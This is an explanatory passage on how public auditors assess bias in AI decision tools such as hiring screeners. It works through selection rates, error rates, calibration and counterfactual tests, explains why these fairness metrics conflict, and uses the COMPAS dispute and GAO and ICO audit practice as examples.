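# Bias metrics for AI systems that can withstand a public audit

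## What a public audit of AI bias examines

A public audit of AI bias checks whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. These are usually protected groups, which share a characteristic that the law protects, such as race, sex, age or disability. A public body carries out the audit, or an independent auditor does so because a law requires it. The organisation whose system is audited is called the auditee.

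Public bodies use automated systems to do a first screening of benefit applications, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Hiring is a good worked example because the tools are common and a regulator has already examined several of them. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2023) cites one count of more than 250 AI tools for personnel work and reports that the average job posting draws over 100 candidates.

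### From an application to a job offer

When an employer uses a tool to recommend job applicants, each applicant uploads a CV, and software extracts features from it, such as past job titles, years of experience and qualifications. A model built from records of earlier applicants or employees turns those features into a score, and the tool recommends anyone who scores at or above a threshold the employer sets. A recruiter reads the recommended applications and invites some people to interview, and the employer makes an offer. A disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups in decisions, scores or errors, can arise at any of these steps, so a figure from one step can easily miss a disparity at another.

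Some of the sorting happens before anyone applies. Fabris and colleagues describe a professional social network whose software recommended women as contacts less often than men with similar success rates. Such contacts affect who hears about a vacancy. People who never hear about the job don't appear in the tool's data, so calculations based on applicants will miss them.

Deleting an applicant's sex or ethnicity from a CV does not remove the information, because other entries correlate with it. Names and spoken languages can point to a migration background, and in a video interview the timbre of a voice can point to gender. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited developers and providers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), providers that did not compare outcomes between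 groups usually relied on removing demographic details and their proxies. Removing these details may help, but a provider can only find out whether it worked by comparing outcomes between groups.

An audit also examines what the model learned to predict. Ground truth is the correct answer, known later, that a prediction is checked against. For a weather forecast, it is whether it rained. For a hiring tool, it should be whether the person did the job well, but employers have no direct record of that. They have managers' ratings, promotions and length of service. Fabris and colleagues cite research in which stereotypes about competence bias supervisors' ratings against female and Black employees. A model that predicted such ratings perfectly would look very accurate while reproducing the supervisors' bias. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses the term "measurement bias"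 for problems like this, where the recorded label is a stand-in for the quantity people care about. Employers also never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and better record-keeping would not close that gap.

Who is in the data also matters. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* distinguishes between a development sample that represents some groups poorly and a model that treats different populations alike even though the same feature means different things for them. Either can make scores less reliable for one group than for another. Careless testing can then hide the problem, because a model tested on its own training data tends to look better than it is. One company in the ICO's audits had tried to split its candidate database into training and testing portions, but it was unclear how it kept them apart in practice.

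The threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. Suppose men's scores average 60 points and women's 57, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A threshold of 50 passes 84% of the men and 76% of the women. A threshold of 75 passes 6.7% of the men and 3.6% of the women. The women's selection rate (the share of the group that receives the favourable decision) drops from nine-tenths of the men's to just over half, even though the model and the applicants are the same. Employers therefore learn little from a vendor's test if they run the tool at a different threshold.

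After the threshold is applied, recruiters may follow the score without much thought, or override it more readily for some applicants than for others. The ICO also found tools with a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Such filtering would skew the shortlist even if the scores were even between groups.

How accurate a score has to be also depends on how much weight people give it. One provider had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test because it considered the tool at least better than random. The ICO noted that the tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, and that training made this clear to the managers using it. It added that being better than random would usually not be enough to comply with data protection law if the tool made recruitment decisions without human intervention.

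The last link is whether the applicant gets the job. The people hired receive ratings and stay or leave, and developers use records of these outcomes to build the next model. Fabris and colleagues describe this feedback across every stage of recruitment. An early disparity can therefore later look like neutral evidence about who succeeds.

Auditors can rarely examine a whole system. With black-box access, they can submit applications and compare the resulting scores, but they cannot inspect the model. Some auditors get less, such as a table of averages from the organization being audited. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to measure how much such restrictions affect estimates of group differences, comparing auditors who had only aggregate statistics with auditors who had individual records and the model's outputs. The Netherlands Court of Audit, however, reported in 2021 that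 the government algorithms it audited were open to analysis and were not black boxes, though most of the algorithms then in use in the Dutch government were relatively simple.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People who argue about whether a hiring tool is biased are often arguing about different things.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts it with random error, which can distort any single result but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased in this sense, and so is a hiring tool that consistently underestimates how well applicants over 50 will perform. Establishing such an error requires comparing the predictions with a ground truth.

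In everyday discussion of AI, "bias" more often means a disparity, such as a tool recommending 40% of the men and 30% of the women. Calculating a disparity requires only the tool's decisions and each person's group. A disparity can exist without any statistical error. If a job requires a driving licence and a smaller share of one group has one, a tool that reads licences perfectly will still recommend that group less often. A tool can also be inaccurate without producing a disparity, for example if it overrates everyone by the same amount.

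In law, "bias" refers to discrimination, meaning a difference in treatment or outcome that is found to be unlawful. Schwartz and colleagues describe its two main forms in the United States. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group. Courts consider statistics in disparate impact cases, but Schwartz and colleagues found no uniform measure of impermissible bias across regulators and courts. Federal appeals courts, for instance, disagree on whether a claimant must show that a gap is large enough to matter in practice, or only that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

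US disability law protects individuals as well as groups. If a test screens out one person because of a disability, the law can require the employer to change the procedure for that person. A tool could therefore screen someone out unlawfully even if disabled and non-disabled applicants receive the same average score.

A metric can show a disparity and, given a ground truth that people have reason to trust, a systematic error. Establishing discrimination requires further evidence and a legal judgement. The size of a gap does not identify its cause. Schwartz and colleagues trace bias in AI to institutions, human judgement, and data and computation, and any of these could produce the same ten-point difference in selection rates.

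### Who carries out the audits

National audit offices have the most developed rules of any public auditors. Their international organisation, INTOSAI, sets out their shared principles in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), which describes an audit as a systematic process of gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether information or actual conditions conform to established criteria. In a compliance audit, auditors must conclude whether an activity follows the rules that govern it, in all material respects. In a performance audit, they must conclude whether a programme works economically, efficiently and effectively, and they usually make recommendations. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* reports that audit offices usually treat AI audits as special cases of compliance or performance audits.

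Public audits of AI seldom examine only bias. The Netherlands Court of Audit analysed three algorithms in detail, using a framework that covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics. Some audits do not examine individual systems for bias at all. SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli state comptroller's office, led a joint audit in which twelve national offices examined how well prepared governments were for AI.

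State audit offices may also audit the agency that oversees an AI tool rather than the tool itself. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That finding concerns how a city department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, so an employer could not cite it as evidence for or against any particular tool.

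Inspectorates oversee a field such as working conditions, schools or health care. An inspector decides whether a particular organisation has broken that field's rules and whether to demand a correction. The inspector uses a bias figure as one piece of evidence about one workplace or service.

Regulators draw conclusions only about the law they enforce. The ICO assessed recruitment tools against data protection law, with the companies' consent, and made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of these in full and the rest in part. The ICO's auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, and read design documents and system specifications. These methods can show whether a provider tests for bias and what it does with the results. They provide weaker evidence that the provider's figures are correct, because recalculating those figures was not a key element of the audits.

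Finally, a law can require companies to commission an independent audit. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless they ensure that a bias audit has been done, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. The wording of such a law determines what the auditor must conclude, which can be much narrower than "this tool is fair".

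### How an audit differs from a developer's own test

Developers also test for bias. The ICO found that many providers compared selection rates between groups and used the four-fifths rule as a minimum. This rule requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An auditor might do the same calculation, but in a different context.

A developer can choose its own pass mark, and the ICO found that providers tended to do so when they tested accuracy. After joint work with four other national audit offices, the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) warned that developers often focus on optimising particular numeric metrics and may therefore neglect fairness, transparency and compliance. An auditor has to state the criteria for judging the system and make them available to the people who will use the audit. INTOSAI asks that these criteria be relevant, understandable,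 complete, reliable and objective.

AI audits often lack suitable criteria. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026), a timeline of the EU's main AI law, reports that the standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The rules for one large class of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

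A public audit also differs in its independence. INTOSAI distinguishes at least three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for the subject of the audit, and the users of the report, such as a parliament or the public. In what INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement, the responsible party produces the measurement and the auditor gathers evidence on whether it is accurate. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Readers of a bias figure should know which kind was done, because "audited" can describe either a company's own number that an outsider checked or a number that the outsider produced.

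Using an outside tester is not enough to make a bias test reliable. One company in the ICO's audits had hired an external organisation to test its candidate search tool for adverse impact, the US employment term for when a neutral procedure selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The organisation used only artificial datasets made for the purpose, so its test provided little evidence about how the tool treated the real candidates in the company's database.

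INTOSAI says audit evidence should be relevant, valid, reliable and sufficient to persuade a knowledgeable person. Its methods include recalculation (recomputing a result) and re-performance (repeating a procedure). The audit file must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous knowledge of the case to follow what the first auditor did and why. This can be difficult with AI because a system's inputs and operations are not always visible, as the US Government Accountability Office notes in its framework *Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

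The conclusion must also be open to challenge. Auditors discuss preliminary findings with the auditee before they report, so a company can point out, for example, that a spreadsheet counted withdrawn applications as rejections. They also make clear whether they offer reasonable assurance, which is high but never absolute, or limited assurance, which means only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a failure. If an auditor preparing a formal opinion cannot get sufficient evidence, and the gap is both material and pervasive, INTOSAI's rules call for a disclaimer, which is a refusal to give an opinion. On that principle, an auditor who has no usable data on applicants' ethnicity should not report that the tool shows no ethnic bias.

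A developer's internal bias figure mostly has to satisfy colleagues who know how it was produced, but a figure in a public audit may be challenged by the vendor's engineers, a rejected applicant's lawyer and a second auditor with access to the file. None of them has any reason to take it on trust. What must be true of a bias figure before an outsider can rely on it?

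## The main bias metrics and why they conflict

An outsider who receives a bias figure first needs to know what it measures. Two careful analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same tool and applicants if one compares how often the tool recommends people from each group and the other compares how often it makes errors about them.

Suppose a hypothetical employer uses a tool to recommend applicants, and receives 1,000 applications from group A and 200 from group B. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 60 are, so the groups' base rates, meaning the shares of applicants who are qualified, are 50% and 30%. In each group, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. We assume for now that somebody knows for certain who is qualified.

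| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 48 |
| Qualified but not recommended | 100 | 12 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 50 | 14 |
| Unqualified and not recommended | 450 | 126 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 200 |

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Written as a formula, the selection rate is:

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{recommended members of the group}}{\text{all members of the group}}$$

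For group A this is 450/1,000, or 45%. For group B it is 62/200, or 31%.

Subtracting one rate from the other gives a difference of 14 percentage points. A tool satisfies demographic parity (also called statistical parity) when this difference is zero. Dividing a group's rate by the highest rate of any group gives the impact ratio, here 31/45, or 0.69.

The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, sets out the four-fifths rule in its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, 80% of 45% is 36%, so the tool fails because it recommends 62 people from group B when it would need to recommend 72. The guidelines' legal standing is now in doubt. According to OPM, the US government's personnel office, a Justice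 Department opinion of June 2026 called them unlawful, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House.

The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule in both directions. A gap below the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting programme brought in applicants who are not typical of their group. If the employer in the example had just run an outreach campaign aimed at inexperienced people in group B, the 31% would be harder to interpret.

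The guidelines also focus on the "bottom line", so enforcement agencies do not usually expect an employer to examine each component of a selection process that shows no adverse impact overall. A screening tool with an impact ratio of 0.69 could therefore go unexamined if interviewers' later decisions offset the disparity. Someone auditing the tool itself would still need its impact ratio.

The difference between two groups' selection rates can give a very different impression from the ratio between them. A tool passes the four-fifths rule when the gap is no more than a fifth of the highest selection rate. This allows a gap of 9 points when the highest rate is 45%, but only 1 point when it is 5%. Yan and Zhang (2022) suggest in *Active Fairness Auditing* that a small demographic parity difference can be thought of as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, but this is true only when selection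 rates are fairly high. A tool that recommends 2% of one group and 1% of another has a difference of only one point, yet its impact ratio of 0.5 fails the rule. If the analyst compares rejections instead, the ratio is 98% to 99%, which looks almost equal. A report therefore has to state which outcome it counts as favourable.

An analyst can compute selection rates without knowing who was qualified, but ignoring qualifications is also the metric's main weakness. If the employer replaced the tool with a lottery for group B and drew 90 of the 200 names, the selection rate would be 45% and the impact ratio a perfect 1.0. But on average the lottery would reject 33 of the 60 qualified applicants, compared with 12 under the original tool.

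These metrics suit decisions that grant an opportunity, especially when there is no reliable record of who deserved it. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions but difficult to justify for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

### Error rates

The error rates compare the tool's decisions with the truth:

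$$\text{false negative rate (FNR)} = \frac{\text{qualified but not recommended}}{\text{all qualified}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate (FPR)} = \frac{\text{unqualified but recommended}}{\text{all unqualified}}$$

In the example, the false negative rate is 20% in both groups (100/500 for group A and 12/60 for group B). The false positive rate is 10% in both (50/500 and 14/140). Chouldechova calls equality on both rates "error rate balance". The tool meets this standard exactly, even though it failed the four-fifths rule. Qualified people have the same chance of a recommendation in group A as in group B, and the same is true of unqualified people.

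The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who are recommended. It is easy to confuse with the share of recommended people who are unqualified, which is 22.6% for group B (14 of the 62 people recommended) and 11.1% for group A.

A "positive" prediction can be good or bad for the person it describes. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified person who gets a recommendation. In a tool that predicts crime, "positive" usually means high risk, so a false positive is a person who would not have reoffended and may lose their liberty.

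Calculating error rates requires an outcome for every applicant, but employers have none for the people they rejected. Experts can grade a sample of applications without seeing the tool's output, though the error rates then depend on the experts' judgement. Comparing error rates also means accepting the base rates as given. If fewer people in group B are qualified because a training scheme excluded them, the comparison will not reveal the exclusion.

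Comparing error rates makes the most sense when a mistake causes identifiable harm to one person, as in pre-trial detention, a fraud investigation or a wrongly refused benefit.

### Precision and calibration

A recruiter reading a shortlist has a different concern, which is how far to trust a recommendation. Precision, also called positive predictive value, measures this:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{qualified and recommended}}{\text{all recommended}}$$

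Precision is 400/450, or 88.9%, for group A and 48/62, or 77.4%, for group B. The tool therefore does not satisfy "predictive parity", which requires equal precision across groups.

Precision requires outcomes only for the people recommended, so it is more practical in hiring than the error rates, although employers learn outcomes only for the people they hire. Precision also doesn't account for anyone the tool passed over. If the tool recommended only the ten strongest applicants from group B, its precision for that group could reach 100% even if it passed over 50 other qualified applicants. The metric suits cases where somebody acts on a label and needs it to be equally reliable for every group.

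Many tools produce a score, and calibration extends the same idea to every score level. Under Chouldechova's definition, a score is well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whatever their group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, \text{group A}) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, \text{group B}) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

Here $S$ is the score and $Y=1$ means the outcome occurs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version in which the score must also match how often the outcome occurs, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the outcome. A score that is too high by the same amount for everyone would satisfy Chouldechova's definition but not theirs.

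The example tool has only two "scores", recommended and not recommended, and neither means the same thing in both groups. Among the people not recommended, 100 of 550 in group A are qualified (18.2%), compared with 12 of 138 in group B (8.7%). A recruiter who knew these figures would have a reason to treat identical outputs differently depending on the applicant's group. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a score creates this incentive when it is not calibrated within groups.

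Checking calibration requires scores, outcomes and enough people at each score level in each group. Splitting Group B's 200 applicants into ten score bands would leave about 20 in each.

A well-calibrated score can still exclude a group. Suppose two groups have the same base rate, with half of each group qualified. The tool has detailed information about the first group and gives half of its members a score of 0.9 and half 0.1. It has little information about the second and gives half 0.6 and half 0.4. The scores are perfectly calibrated if 90% of the people who scored 0.9 turn out to be qualified, 10% of those who scored 0.1, and likewise for 0.6 and 0.4. But an employer who accepts everyone above 0.7 will take half of the first group and nobody from the second. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes how groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to receive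 less extreme scores, so selecting by score is likely to under-represent them. The EEOC's guidelines contain a related caution that evidence good enough to justify using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking people by it.

Calibration is most useful for a score that people read as a probability, such as a medical risk estimate. It is not enough when an organisation uses the score only to select the top-ranked people.

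### Changing only the protected characteristic

All the metrics so far compare different people. A counterfactual test compares an application with an altered copy of itself. The auditor submits the application, changes the protected characteristic, submits it again and records whether the outcome changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{applications whose outcome changes}}{\text{applications tested}}$$

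Suppose the auditor resubmits group B's 200 applications marked as group A. If the tool uses only qualifications, it recommends the same 62 people and the flip rate is zero. The tool passes this test, although its impact ratio is still 0.69.

The auditor should report the direction of the flips as well as their number. If seven people gain a recommendation and seven lose one, group B's selection rate stays at 31%, even though changing the group marker changed the result for 14 people.

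To run a counterfactual test, an auditor needs enough access to the tool to run altered inputs through it, but doesn't need outcome data or any applicant's real group. The test is suited to checking whether a system treats someone differently because of the characteristic itself, which is close to the legal idea of disparate treatment.

If the auditor edits only the field for sex or ethnicity, a tool that ignores that field passes automatically, so the test can miss bias that enters through names, languages and other entries that may reveal the group. The auditor could change those too, but then has to decide where to stop. If a woman's CV shows a career break after childbirth, a male version might keep the break or lose it, and the two versions test different things. Interpreting the result therefore requires a clear list of the changes the auditor made.

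### Why the criteria cannot all hold

Auditors often sort group metrics into three families. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) call them independence (equal selection rates), separation (equal error rates) and sufficiency (equal precision or calibration). When base rates differ between groups, even a well-built tool generally can't satisfy all three.

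Chouldechova derives an equation that links a group's base rate $p$ to its precision and error rates:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any tool and any group with at least one correct recommendation. Rearranging it makes the reason for the conflict easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

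The last fraction is how many times more likely the tool is to recommend a qualified person than an unqualified one. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, in both groups. Group A has one qualified applicant for every unqualified one, so its shortlist has eight qualified applicants for every unqualified one, a precision of 88.9%. Group B has three qualified applicants for every seven unqualified, so its shortlist has 24 for every seven, a precision of 77.4%. Because the groups start from different odds, equal error rates lead to unequal precision.

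The selection rates differ for a similar reason:

$$\text{selection rate} = p \times (1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if the tool recommends qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

The employer could try to fix one metric at a time. It might gather better information about group B and stop recommending eight of the 14 unqualified applicants. Or it might lower group B's threshold, if the law allows that, and recommend four more qualified and six more unqualified people. Group A's results stay the same in either case.

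| Group B under each version | Recommended | Impact ratio | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 62 | 0.69 | 20% | 10% | 77.4% |
| Precision matched to group A | 54 | 0.60 | 20% | 4.3% | 88.9% |
| Lower threshold for group B | 72 | 0.80 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 72.2% |

Matching precision pushes the impact ratio further below 0.8. Meeting the four-fifths rule widens the gap in precision and makes the error rates unequal.

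Greater accuracy would not remove the conflict with the four-fifths rule either. A perfect tool would recommend all 500 qualified people in group A and all 60 in group B. It would make no errors and have 100% precision in both groups, but its selection rates would be 50% and 30%. The resulting impact ratio of 0.60 is worse than the flawed tool's 0.69.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result for scores. A score can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't.

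The reasoning is short. Let $y$ be the average score of qualified people and $x$ the average score of unqualified people, the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score has to equal its base rate $p$, so

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y).$$

Unless prediction is perfect ($x = 0$ and $y = 1$), only one base rate $p$ satisfies this equation, so two groups with the same $x$ and $y$ must have the same base rate.

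Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of the two special cases. The closer the conditions are to holding exactly, the closer the data must be, so allowing small tolerances doesn't easily resolve the conflict. The result applies to human decision-makers as well as software, so replacing a tool with a panel of recruiters would not avoid it.

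### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores in Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years and treats a medium or high score as a prediction that it will happen. Its counts give these figures:

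| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low-risk score.

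Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Among defendants scored as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so the label meant roughly the same for both groups. Chouldechova cites other researchers who found that COMPAS also satisfied calibration.

Both sides' figures are compatible, as Chouldechova's equation shows. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal precision for both groups must have at least one error rate that differs between them. Critics had called ProPublica's cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a substantial imbalance remained at a stricter cut-off. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of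 prior offences and severity of the charge.

In Chouldechova's analysis, if Black defendants had the white group's precision and false positive rate, their false negative rate would have to rise from 28% to around 70%, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. By the same equation, giving Black defendants both of the white group's error rates would raise their precision to about 70%, against 59% for white defendants. A higher-risk score would then be noticeably weaker evidence that a white defendant would reoffend. Chouldechova thinks accepting unequal precision may be the better option, at least in some cases.

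The incompatibility results show that some imbalance was unavoidable, but they do not clear COMPAS, because the size of the imbalance also depends on how accurate the tool is. ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants 63.6% of the time, so a more accurate tool could plausibly have made fewer errors in both groups.

The results also don't determine how much harm an imbalance does. Chouldechova calculates the harm for a simple sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants receive the maximum penalty and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum is twelve months and the minimum is zero, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who will not reoffend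 would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts.

A tool that does well on a metric for race can fail the same metric for sex. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Anyone who assumed "high risk" meant the same for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

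### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

The calculations so far have treated the recorded outcome as the truth. For COMPAS the outcome of interest is a new offence, but the record shows only a new arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as not having reoffended may have done so without being caught. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and the error rates and precision are wrong as well.

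Biased labels can make a good tool look bad, or the reverse. In the earlier example, if managers underrate 20 of group B's 60 qualified people, the records will show only 40. The original tool still recommends 80% of the truly qualified, including 16 of the 20 underrated people. An auditor relying on the records will count those 16 as mistakes, so the tool will appear to recommend too many unqualified people from group B. Its measured false positive rate for group B becomes 30/160, or 18.8%, against 10% for group A, and its measured precision for group B drops to 51.6%.

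Now suppose the vendor trains a new tool on these records. It recommends 80% of the people recorded as qualified and 10% of everyone else. The auditor finds a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so the tool appears to treat the groups equally. But it recommends only 34 of the 60 people in group B who are actually qualified, so its true false negative rate for that group is 43%. A larger test set would not reveal the problem, because the additional records would contain the same bias.

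Calibration doesn't protect against biased labels, since a score can match biased records perfectly. Selection rates and counterfactual tests don't use outcomes, so biased labels cannot distort their calculation. The new tool's impact ratio is 0.53, down from 0.69, and an auditor would at least ask why. But the auditor could not tell from the ratio alone whether the managers' ratings or a real difference in qualifications caused it.

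Ordinary data errors affect some metrics more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in constructing ProPublica's two-year dataset inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among those who did. Precision changed more because it is calculated across both groups. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica published them, Chouldechova's equation gives a precision of about 52% with the corrected base rate, down from 61%. A second analyst who fixed this one mistake would roughly confirm ProPublica's central finding but get a noticeably different figure for the metric that Northpointe preferred.

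### Choosing a metric is a policy decision

Mathematical proofs can establish which combinations of metrics are impossible, but they don't determine which metric an agency should give up. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to settle conflicts between definitions of fairness. The choice depends on how a decision affects people and who should bear the harm from its mistakes.

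The same score can call for different metrics in different uses. When a court uses a risk score to set penalties, a false positive means someone is punished more harshly without cause. Chouldechova notes that other agencies use such scores to direct support to high-risk people. There, a false negative may be the more serious injustice, because someone who needs help does not receive it. She also cites estimates that, in predicting reoffending, missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm. The range is wide, and any single ratio weighs harm to future victims against harm to defendants.

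A public body needs a reason for its choice of metric that is connected to the decision under audit, such as a legal duty to monitor selection rates or evidence that the outcome records are too biased to give reliable error rates. Godinot and colleagues study demographic parity partly because it needs no ground truth and is a standard example in the literature. Those reasons are sensible in a paper about the limits of auditing methods, but convenience is a poor basis for choosing a metric in a public audit.

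The agency should put its reason for choosing a metric in writing, preferably before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the vendor in the example can report equal error rates, a rejected applicant's lawyer can report an impact ratio of 0.69, and each can say that their metric was the obvious one. The written justification would state what the tool decides, which mistakes matter most and to whom, where the labels come from, and why people should trust them. It would also give the results on the metrics the agency did not choose. For the invented employer, it would report the 0.69 and the gap in precision alongside the equal error rates, and explain why one of them should decide whether the tool stays in use.

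## What auditors require of a bias metric

An agency that has chosen a bias metric and written down its reasons still has to persuade an auditor to rely on the result. The auditor wants to know exactly what the figure counts and whether someone else would get the same result. Several national audit offices have published the questions they ask. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives particular detail on the evidence its auditors collect.

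GAO built its 2021 framework from a forum of 23 experts, 34 interviews and 68 publications. It included a practice only if at least two independent sources described it as important. This shows that specialists agreed on the practices, but not that audits using them catch more bias.

### Precise, consistent and reproducible

GAO tells organisations to define performance metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", both for each component of a system and for the system as a whole. It expects those metrics to cover bias and equity as well as accuracy, safety and security. In a hiring tool, for example, one component might read the CVs and another might score them. If the first misreads foreign qualifications, testing the second on clean data won't reveal the problem.

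A definition that looks exact can still allow different results. The hypothetical employer's tool recommended 450 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 62 of 200 from group B. Asked to report "the ratio of selection rates", one analyst might divide group B's rate by group A's and get 0.69. A second might divide group B's rate by the rate for all applicants and get 0.73. A third might find that the tool could not open 20 of group B's CVs, exclude those applicants, divide by group A's rate and get 0.77. All three could defend their method, so the written definition has to specify which one to use.

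To be consistent, a metric must keep the same definition over time. If an employer counts recommendations in spring and interview invitations in autumn, it can't compare the two ratios to tell whether the tool improved. GAO's auditors also check whether a metric is consistent with the system's goals. An employer that wants to find every qualified applicant would have trouble justifying precision as its only metric, because precision leaves out the qualified people the tool passed over.

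GAO wants organisations to document their test plans so that auditors and other outside assessors can "reasonably reproduce" the results. Participants in its forum also wanted organisations to give those assessors the test results, the change logs and a copy of the model or its code. The auditors then run test cases through the model themselves. The word "reasonably" leaves some room for systems whose output varies between runs, but their records should include the settings and the number of runs. GAO acknowledges that vendors sometimes keep a system's workings secret for commercial reasons, so a buyer who wants auditors to be able to reproduce a figure should secure access in the contract.

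A metric can meet all three conditions and still measure the wrong thing. If managers underrated group B, competent analysts would all compute the same incorrect false positive rate from the employer's records. GAO's guidance on data reliability addresses this separately by requiring data to be valid measures of the concept in question, as well as complete and accurate.

### Bias in the data and in the outputs

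GAO has auditors look for bias in the data (practice 2.7) and in the system's results (practice 3.8). The table lists what auditors ask and collect for these two practices and for those on metrics and testing.

| Practice | Questions | Documents and data | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics (3.2, 3.6) | Which metrics did the organisation develop, and why? Who is responsible for them? Do they fit the system's goals? | Performance plans, component specifications, documentation of the metrics | Programme managers, developers |
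| Testing (3.3, 3.7) | How did the organisation choose its techniques? Did it run stress tests? Can affected people test the system and give feedback? | Test methods and results, the model, its code and settings, training procedures | Data scientists, engineers, developers, programme managers |
| Bias in data (2.7) | Has the organisation identified and reduced statistical, contextual and historical bias? | Development data, relevant laws, standards and guidance | Data staff, legal and policy officers, social scientists, civil liberties advocates |
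| Bias in outputs (3.8) | Does the system perform differently for different populations? Which populations does it affect? What did the organisation do about disparities, and did that work? | Performance results, records of corrective measures, relevant laws and professional standards | Technical staff, legal and policy officers, social scientists, civil liberties advocates |

Civil liberties advocates can help check a bias metric by pointing out comparisons that nobody made. For example, an association of deaf people might ask for separate results for applicants who use sign language in video interviews, a group the employer had never thought to record.

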